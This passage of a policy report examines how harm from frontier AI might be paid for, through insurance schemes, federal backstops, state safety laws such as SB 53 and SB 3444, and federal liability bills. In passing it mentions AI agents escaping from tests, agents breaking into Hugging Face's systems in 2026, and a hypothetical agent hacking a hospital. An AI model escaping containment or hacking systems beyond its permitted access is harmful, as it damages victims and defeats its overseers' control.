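The main case against relying on insurers comes from Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and Josephine Wolff of Tufts University. According to Allen's summary of their 2025 paper on the lessons of cybersecurity, they conclude that cyber insurance largely failed to make companies safer. Insurers competed by offering lower prices and wider cover instead of demanding better security. They set shallow security requirements and enforced them inconsistently. They also routinely reimbursed customers' ransom payments, which arguably financed further attacks.

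An article on the OECD's AI website, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, takes a much more favourable view. It notes that applicants for cyber insurance must answer long questionnaires about their security and pay less if they have good safeguards. However, a questionnaire records what a company says it does, and Schwarcz and Wolff complain that insurers seldom checked those claims.

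Cyber insurers sold policies to thousands of companies, so inspecting each one thoroughly would have cost too much. An insurer of frontier developers would have only a handful of customers and could afford to inspect them all. If it were the only such insurer, no rival could undercut it. These differences make the record of cyber insurance a stronger argument against a broad mandate than against a narrow one. But cyber insurers learned slowly even with frequent claims, and an insurer of AI catastrophes might have no claims for decades.

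Allen accepts most of the criticism and concludes that insurers need better information before they can improve safety. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that insurers need better information, and they want regulators to require companies to report AI incidents in a standard form.

### A mutual insurer and catastrophe bonds

In *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, Dattani, Trout and Rune Kvist (2026) propose that frontier developers form a mutual insurer. It would enforce safety standards, pool research and have members review one another's incidents. All three work at AIUC, and the industry would need people with their expertise if it adopted their proposal.

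A mutual gives every developer a reason to care about the others' safety. Suppose five developers each put $10 billion into one. If one of them causes $50 billion of harm, its rivals lose $40 billion, so they will want strict inspections. But the developer that caused the harm loses only $10 billion. Without the mutual, a developer with $200 billion would have to pay the full $50 billion. The mutual therefore weakens a developer's incentive to prevent accidents it could afford to pay for itself. The members could avoid this by adopting Friedman's rule that rivals pay only after the responsible developer's assets have run out, or by charging riskier members much more.

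Inspection would also be harder to arrange than it is for reactors. Electricity companies in different regions rarely compete, but AI developers would have to show their unreleased models to an insurer owned by their rivals. The members could also agree on lenient standards.

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. An insurer might sell $1 billion of three-year bonds and keep the proceeds in a separate account. Investors receive interest well above the normal rate. If a specified disaster happens within the three years, they lose their money and the insurer uses it to pay claims. Carpenter notes that some writers want to adapt these bonds from climate risks to AI.

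The bondholders' money is already in the account when the disaster happens, so victims don't depend on anyone's solvency. The interest rate would also be public, so regulators and the developer's shareholders would notice if investors demanded twice as much after the developer released a new model. But bondholders don't inspect laboratories, so the bonds would make a developer more careful only if its own record affected the interest it paid.

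The bonds would also need a precise definition of the disaster. If they paid only when AI had caused an epidemic, investors and insurers could argue about the cause for years. If they paid after any epidemic with 100,000 deaths, the money would arrive sooner, but the price would mostly reflect the risk of natural epidemics. A large AI disaster might also cause a financial crash, so investors would lose money on the bonds when they could least afford it.

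### Compulsory cover and a federal backstop

A mutual or bonds would do little if developers could go without insurance. Weil wants the law to require cover that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for compulsory insurance like that for nuclear plants. For example, a developer might need $500 million of cover for an ordinary model and $20 billion for one that could help a beginner make a pathogen. It would then pay premiums for that danger before releasing the model, when it could still remove the capability or delay the release.

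Requiring more insurance for more dangerous models would reward developers for making safer models, but also for running tests that failed to find the danger. If the larger policy cost $1 billion a year more, a developer would save that much by persuading the insurer that its model fell just below the threshold. An independent party would therefore have to do the measuring. The government would also have to decide what to do if no insurer offered $20 billion of coverage. Enforcing the requirement would ban the model, while waiving it would leave the most dangerous models with the least insurance relative to their risk.

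Allen's CSIS paper makes four proposals, the last of which is a government backstop. The first is a database of AI incidents. Companies could report routine failures anonymously in return for some protection from enforcement, as American pilots do, while the law would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Second, state and federal officials would review the new exclusions and set a deadline for insurers to say whether each type of policy covers AI, as the insurance market Lloyd's of London did for cyber risks from 2019. Third, under an idea taken from Fathom, licensed private bodies would check AI systems against published standards, so that insurers had something better to rely on than customers' own descriptions.

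These measures would mainly help with ordinary AI insurance. Insurers could use a database of chatbot errors to price that risk. It would help them less in estimating the chance of an engineered pandemic, although reports of near misses, such as agents escaping from tests, could be useful.

For catastrophic losses, Allen prefers the layered nuclear scheme to the federal terrorism programme. He cites a warning in the AIUC-led report that the terrorism programme works in practice as a subsidy. He also cites its sketch of a scheme in which insurers cover about the first $500 million, the AI industry pays the next few tens of billions, and the government provides a backstop. He wants Congress to decide in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe and who certifies one, to avoid a repeat of Merck's dispute over acts of war.

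If a model did $200 billion of harm under such a scheme, insurers would pay $500 million, five developers would split the next $30 billion equally, and taxpayers would pay the remaining $169.5 billion. If the law also protected the responsible developer from further claims, as the nuclear scheme does, a developer with $200 billion in assets would lose $6 billion instead of everything. Its financial incentive to prevent the accident would shrink by 97%, unless insurers or regulators made up the difference. Congress could avoid this by paying victims promptly and then recovering the money from the responsible developer until its assets ran out.

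Allen argues that if the optimists about AI insurance are right, the backstop would never pay out and so would cost nothing. But even if nobody ever claims on it, a free guarantee lets developers and insurers take risks that they would otherwise have to pay someone to bear, and some of those risks may not be worth taking. Congress could charge for the guarantee, but to set the price it would need the same estimate of the risk that private insurers have been unable to make.

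## What legislatures and governments have chosen

Congress has not created the backstop that Allen wants, or passed any other law on who pays after an AI disaster. California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws that impose duties and fines on frontier developers but leave victims' existing rights to sue unchanged. Some legislators have proposed removing those rights, while others have proposed making the lawsuits easier to win. No federal bill of either kind had passed when Congress recessed for the November 2026 elections.

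### Duties and fines, but no new right to sue

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers of very expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, which included mass casualties from a biological weapon and cyberattacks on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The state's attorney general could have sued developers who broke the law, but the bill gave victims no right to sue. If a violation had injured people or damaged property, the fine could have reached 10% of what the developer had spent on computing power to train the model, or $100 million if the developer had spent $1 billion. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only large, expensive models and he thought smaller ones could be just as dangerous.

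In 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53, which is much milder than SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect it. These developers each have annual revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

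New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and works much the same way. The legislature originally set fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated them down to $1 million and $3 million.

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, was the first state law to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm* (2026). The audits are annual and start in 2028. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if the danger is imminent. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so anyone injured by a model has to rely on negligence, product liability and other existing claims.

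Fines of this size give a developer almost no financial reason to prevent a catastrophe. The developer in the earlier example would not spend $5 billion on a precaution to avoid $1 billion in expected losses, so it would not spend that much to avoid a $1 million fine.

The laws could also affect who pays indirectly, by giving plaintiffs evidence. In most states, a jury can treat breaking a safety law as carelessness if legislators meant the law to prevent that kind of harm. A developer would argue that a rule about publishing documents is not that kind of law, but it would still have trouble explaining to a jury why it ignored its own plan or an auditor's warning. But each developer writes its own plan, and one that promises less leaves fewer commitments that a plaintiff or the attorney general can accuse it of breaking.

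### Illinois's proposed shield

In February 2026 Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced a bill in Illinois to limit developers' liability. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a company would escape liability for "critical harms" from its frontier model as long as it had not acted intentionally or recklessly in causing them and had posted a safety protocol and a transparency report online.

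Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site for the advertising trade. The harm also had to come either from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from a model acting, without meaningful human involvement, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A cyberattack that a human hacker directed with a model's help would apparently have stayed under ordinary law.

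The attack in the pathogen example would have qualified. To win their $15 billion, the 3,000 families would have had to prove recklessness, not just carelessness. Oddly, the threshold also means that a developer that was careless but not reckless could have owed about $495 million if the same attack had killed 99 people and injured nobody else, but nothing if it had killed 3,000.

The recklessness standard would also have discouraged testing, as any rule does that makes developers pay only for dangers they knew about.

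In return for this protection, developers would mostly have had to describe their safety practices. They would have needed a safety protocol covering areas including testing, risk thresholds, safeguards and cybersecurity, but could have redacted trade secrets. A new model would not have needed a new protocol if the developer did not reasonably foresee any material difference from a model it had already evaluated. Developers could also have complied by accepting the EU's safety requirements for the most capable general-purpose models, or by agreeing to give a federal agency access to their models for evaluation. The agreement with the agency would have let outsiders test the model, but the shield would not have depended on the results.

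OpenAI supported the bill. Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified that federal rules were needed to avoid inconsistent state requirements, which might create friction without improving safety much. She said state laws could help if they moved towards a common federal system. A spokesperson said the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology.

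Avoiding a patchwork of state laws is a reasonable argument for common testing and reporting rules. It doesn't justify taking away victims' claims, since California and New York had already adopted similar reporting rules without shielding developers from liability. A better argument for protection is that full liability might stop developers from releasing models whose benefits go mostly to other people. But SB 3444 would have protected the developer of any model with the right documents, whether or not the model was useful.

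Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state government relations, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*). The company instead backed SB 3261, which would have required developers to publish safety plans, created an incident-reporting system and made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. As Munis describes it, SB 3261 included no similar liability for catastrophes, so Anthropic was defending existing tort law in those cases rather than asking for stricter rules.

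Legal scholars were critical too. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that companies in highly dangerous industries usually owe damages whatever their state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove where AI was involved. Weil called the bill's approach "pretty indefensible". In *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, Weil, Mackenzie Arnold and Bullock (2025) had already warned California's advisers that such shields are "a risky bet" while nobody knows how large the risks are or how to reduce them reliably.

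The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that opposed the shield, polled people in Illinois. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, told Wired that the group asked "whether they think AI companies should be exempt from liability" and that 90% were against it (reprinted in Miller (2026), *It's just a bill*). This is Wisor's summary, and the actual wording of the question may have been different. Even a fairly worded question about exemption would not show whether people want the developer, the deployer or the taxpayer to cover what a bankrupt company cannot. But the majority was so large that most people would probably have opposed an exemption even if the question had been more neutral.

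Cunningham said in April that it was "highly unlikely that the final product will include sweeping liability relief". The bill was then in committee, with a deadline of 24 April. In July, Illinois enacted a different bill, SB 315, which contains no liability shield.

### Narrower shields

In Congress, Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the RISE Act in June 2025. It would protect developers from lawsuits over errors made by AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use in their work for clients, if the developer discloses certain information about the model. Professionals would remain responsible for checking the tool's output, and reckless developers would not be protected. The act is closer to Calabresi's reasoning than the Illinois bill is, because a doctor can often catch a wrong dose more easily than the developer can. It would have little effect on who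 pays for a catastrophe, because people killed in an attack would not be clients of a professional using the tool.

Under California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, private bodies designated by the state would have certified AI models, and certification would have helped a developer defend itself against claims for injury and property damage. This approach is better for the public than SB 3444 because someone other than the developer would have examined the model, but it would still have had the weaknesses of other compliance defences.

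### Bills that would make developers easier to sue

The main federal bill on product liability for AI is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products and let individuals, groups of victims, state attorneys general and the US attorney general sue developers in federal court, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. The text on Congress.wiki would make a developer liable if it "failed to exercise reasonable care" in designing the product and that failure was "a proximate cause of harm". Victims could also sue over missing warnings, broken promises about the product or, under strict liability, an unreasonably dangerous product.

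For the families in the pathogen example, the Act would settle whether a model is a product. But they would still have to prove proximate cause, and the developer could still cite the fertiliser case.

The Act would stop developers from enforcing contract terms that unreasonably limited their liability, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) reports that one large provider's current terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, so this provision could change how developers and deployers share a loss. A deployer could ask the court to be dropped from the case if the developer was available and solvent, so victims would have most reason to pursue deployers when the developer could not pay. The Act would also apply to harm that happened before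 it passed, if victims sued afterwards, though defendants would probably challenge this as unfair. Two more senators joined as sponsors in March 2026, but PolicyRisk records no votes.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a broader draft in March 2026. Developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty over physical, financial and reputational harm. If a design was "manifestly unreasonable", victims would not have to show that a better one existed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). That could help victims of a frontier model, who may find it very hard to describe a safer model that nobody has built. Ordinary negligence law mostly excludes financial harm. If the draft let businesses claim for closures during an epidemic, the developer in the pathogen example could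 face claims for most of the $215 billion in total harm instead of about $15 billion.

After the agent break-ins of 2026, Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. The bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to companies that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage by hacking. Developers would be liable if they failed to build in reasonable safeguards when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack (MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*).

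This would remove one obstacle for Hugging Face and other victims, who would no longer have to show that somebody at the developer intended the break-in. The words "had reason to know" would also prevent a developer from escaping liability by not testing its agents' hacking skills. Murphy said that company heads could go to prison. That threat, unlike the threat of damages, does not weaken when the harm exceeds the company's assets, although prosecutors would have to prove what a particular executive knew or should have known.

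On 7 October Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Most victims of a catastrophe would be third parties, so the draft may matter more to them than a bill aimed at customers. The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published her own plan for catastrophic AI risks the same day, according to Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

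State legislators disagree about how strictly to hold AI developers liable. Weil has worked with lawmakers in New York and Rhode Island on bills that would increase developers' liability. Vermont's H.792 (2026) would apply product liability to AI but hold a developer liable "only if" it failed to take reasonable care. Without the bill, courts could hold developers strictly liable for some defects, so it might help developers more than victims.

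The most far-reaching text is a model bill that the Future of Life Institute (2026) published in July 2026, alongside its model bill on product liability. It did not come from a legislature, but states could adopt it. The bill declares the development and release of a frontier model "an abnormally dangerous activity" and makes developers strictly liable for "all catastrophic harm" that their models cause. This is the rule Weil wants, and it avoids the problems that victims would face under the Restatements.

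Under this model bill, developers could not escape liability by claiming that their AI "acted on its own". MultiState's *Who Pays When AI Causes Harm?* recounts that Air Canada tried a similar defence, calling its chatbot a "separate legal entity", and that a Canadian tribunal rejected it. If several frontier developers had contributed to the AI, victims could collect full damages from any of them. That could matter if one company had built a dangerous system from another's published weights. Unlike Friedman's proposal, the bill would not make unrelated rivals pay, so victims would still not be fully compensated if the harm exceeded the responsible companies' assets.

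SB 3444 would have removed liability for carelessness once the harm became catastrophic, whereas the Future of Life Institute's bill would impose strict liability from that point. Under the Institute's rule, a developer would be liable for the largest damages even if it had taken care, but it would also have the strongest reason to consider whether to release the model at all.

### Federal bills that would override state laws

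Trahan is also a main sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, with the California Republican Jay Obernolte. They introduced it in July 2026. It would require large developers to publish information about their models, write plans for managing severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent audits.

The government could also order a developer to restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million per violation per day, and wilful disobedience would be a crime, according to a summary by Lori Trahan's office (2026). The threat of prosecution would probably deter developers more than the fine. In the earlier example, a three-month delay cost a developer $4 billion in profits, or about $44 million a day, so that developer would save money by disobeying and paying the fine for a single violation.

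In return, the bill would restrict state law. The press release from sponsor Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, describes "a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing, and reporting of catastrophic risk". Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, cites Trahan's office as saying that California, New York and Illinois would lose control of their frontier safety laws. Those laws do not determine who compensates victims, so replacing them would not by itself change who pays.

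But the office's summary describes the restriction more broadly, as a ban on states' "imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers" concerning catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that a state law making it strictly liable for catastrophes imposes such an obligation. The US Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), ruling that a federal ban on extra state "requirements" for approved medical devices also barred patients' lawsuits against the manufacturer. Clear wording that preserves tort claims, as Weil recommends, would avoid years of litigation over this question.

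Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thought an earlier, broader draft by the same two sponsors contained the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed. But in *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026), he judged the draft harmful overall because it overrode so many state laws. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected after the sponsors revised the draft. The group's president, Brad Carson, said the private auditing market the bill relies on would take years to develop, and the states' safeguards would be gone in the meantime.

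Anthropic sent members of Congress its own draft AI safety bill in October 2026. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model that posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage. No other federal agency could suspend a model (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*). A court order could prevent harm that no developer could pay for, but only if somebody recognised the danger in time. Independent evaluators would have to report imminent risks within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Developers could pay these evaluators, but the payment could not depend on the result.

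According to Baker Botts, the draft would override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. The firm does not list tort law among the areas affected, and the published summaries mention neither a liability shield for developers nor a new right for victims. In June Anthropic had written that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law". Bullock called the company's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

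Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November, and that a combined AI bill could reach the House floor in December.

### The Trump administration's position

The administration has preferred lawsuits to new safety rules, at least in its public statements. Bessent told a House committee in September that Congress should not give AI companies a "blank check on liability", FedScoop reports. A few days later, he said on CNBC that a company could not warn of a 10% chance of extinction and then ask the government to take over its liability, and that the labs could "slow down any time they want to" (Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

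Bessent seems to have combined two different requests. OpenAI had supported a liability shield in Illinois, while Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked that September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Competitors that agree to delay their products can break antitrust law, which forbids collusion. A waiver would let them discuss safety without fear of breaking that law, but people injured by a model could still sue its developer. Hawley treated the two questions separately, rejecting an antitrust exemption and calling for more liability in the same speech, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. An antitrust waiver could even help developers pay for a disaster, because they would probably need one before they could inspect each other's models through a mutual insurer.

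The administration's reliance on liability is also hard to reconcile with its policy on state AI laws, because American tort law is mostly state law. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws and wrote that "States should not be permitted to regulate AI development". A December 2025 order had already told the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). If Congress stopped states from making developers strictly liable, victims would depend on existing law, whose weaknesses Eastland's experts describe.

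At the end of September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord endorsing outside auditors and precautions against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended behaviour by models. Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. A plaintiff might still use it as evidence of what the companies considered reasonable care.

Trump also set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its initial mandate is 120 days, and its founding document holds laboratories ultimately responsible for the risks their models create, according to Notizie.it's *Super Intelligence Force*. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and take "swift, decisive action to remedy any and all harm". It threatened companies that failed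 to take responsibility but named no penalty. Legal experts told Eastland that existing cybersecurity and product liability laws might not be strong enough to back the threat.

On 12 November the task force took a softer line, but reports differ on who would benefit. In *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026), an unnamed official says the task force advised agencies to limit "regulatory liability" for the next 12 months, and perhaps longer. The article presents this as an incentive for AI companies to report incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* cites an administration spokesperson's statement about critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, that report attacks on themselves. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*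 quotes the task force, which was concerned for "organizations that only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place".

The task force described companies overwhelmed by AI-driven attacks, and the spokesperson's statement is consistent with that, so the relief is most likely for victims of attacks. The idea that it was for developers comes from one unnamed official's account of a private meeting. An AI company could still benefit if it were attacked, as Hugging Face was by OpenAI's agents.

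If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers and stole patients' records, a regulator that followed the advice would not punish the hospital for weak security. The hospital would then have less to lose by reporting the attack, but also slightly less reason to improve its defences. The advice applies only to regulators, so the patients could still sue the hospital, and both the patients and the hospital could still sue the agent's developer.
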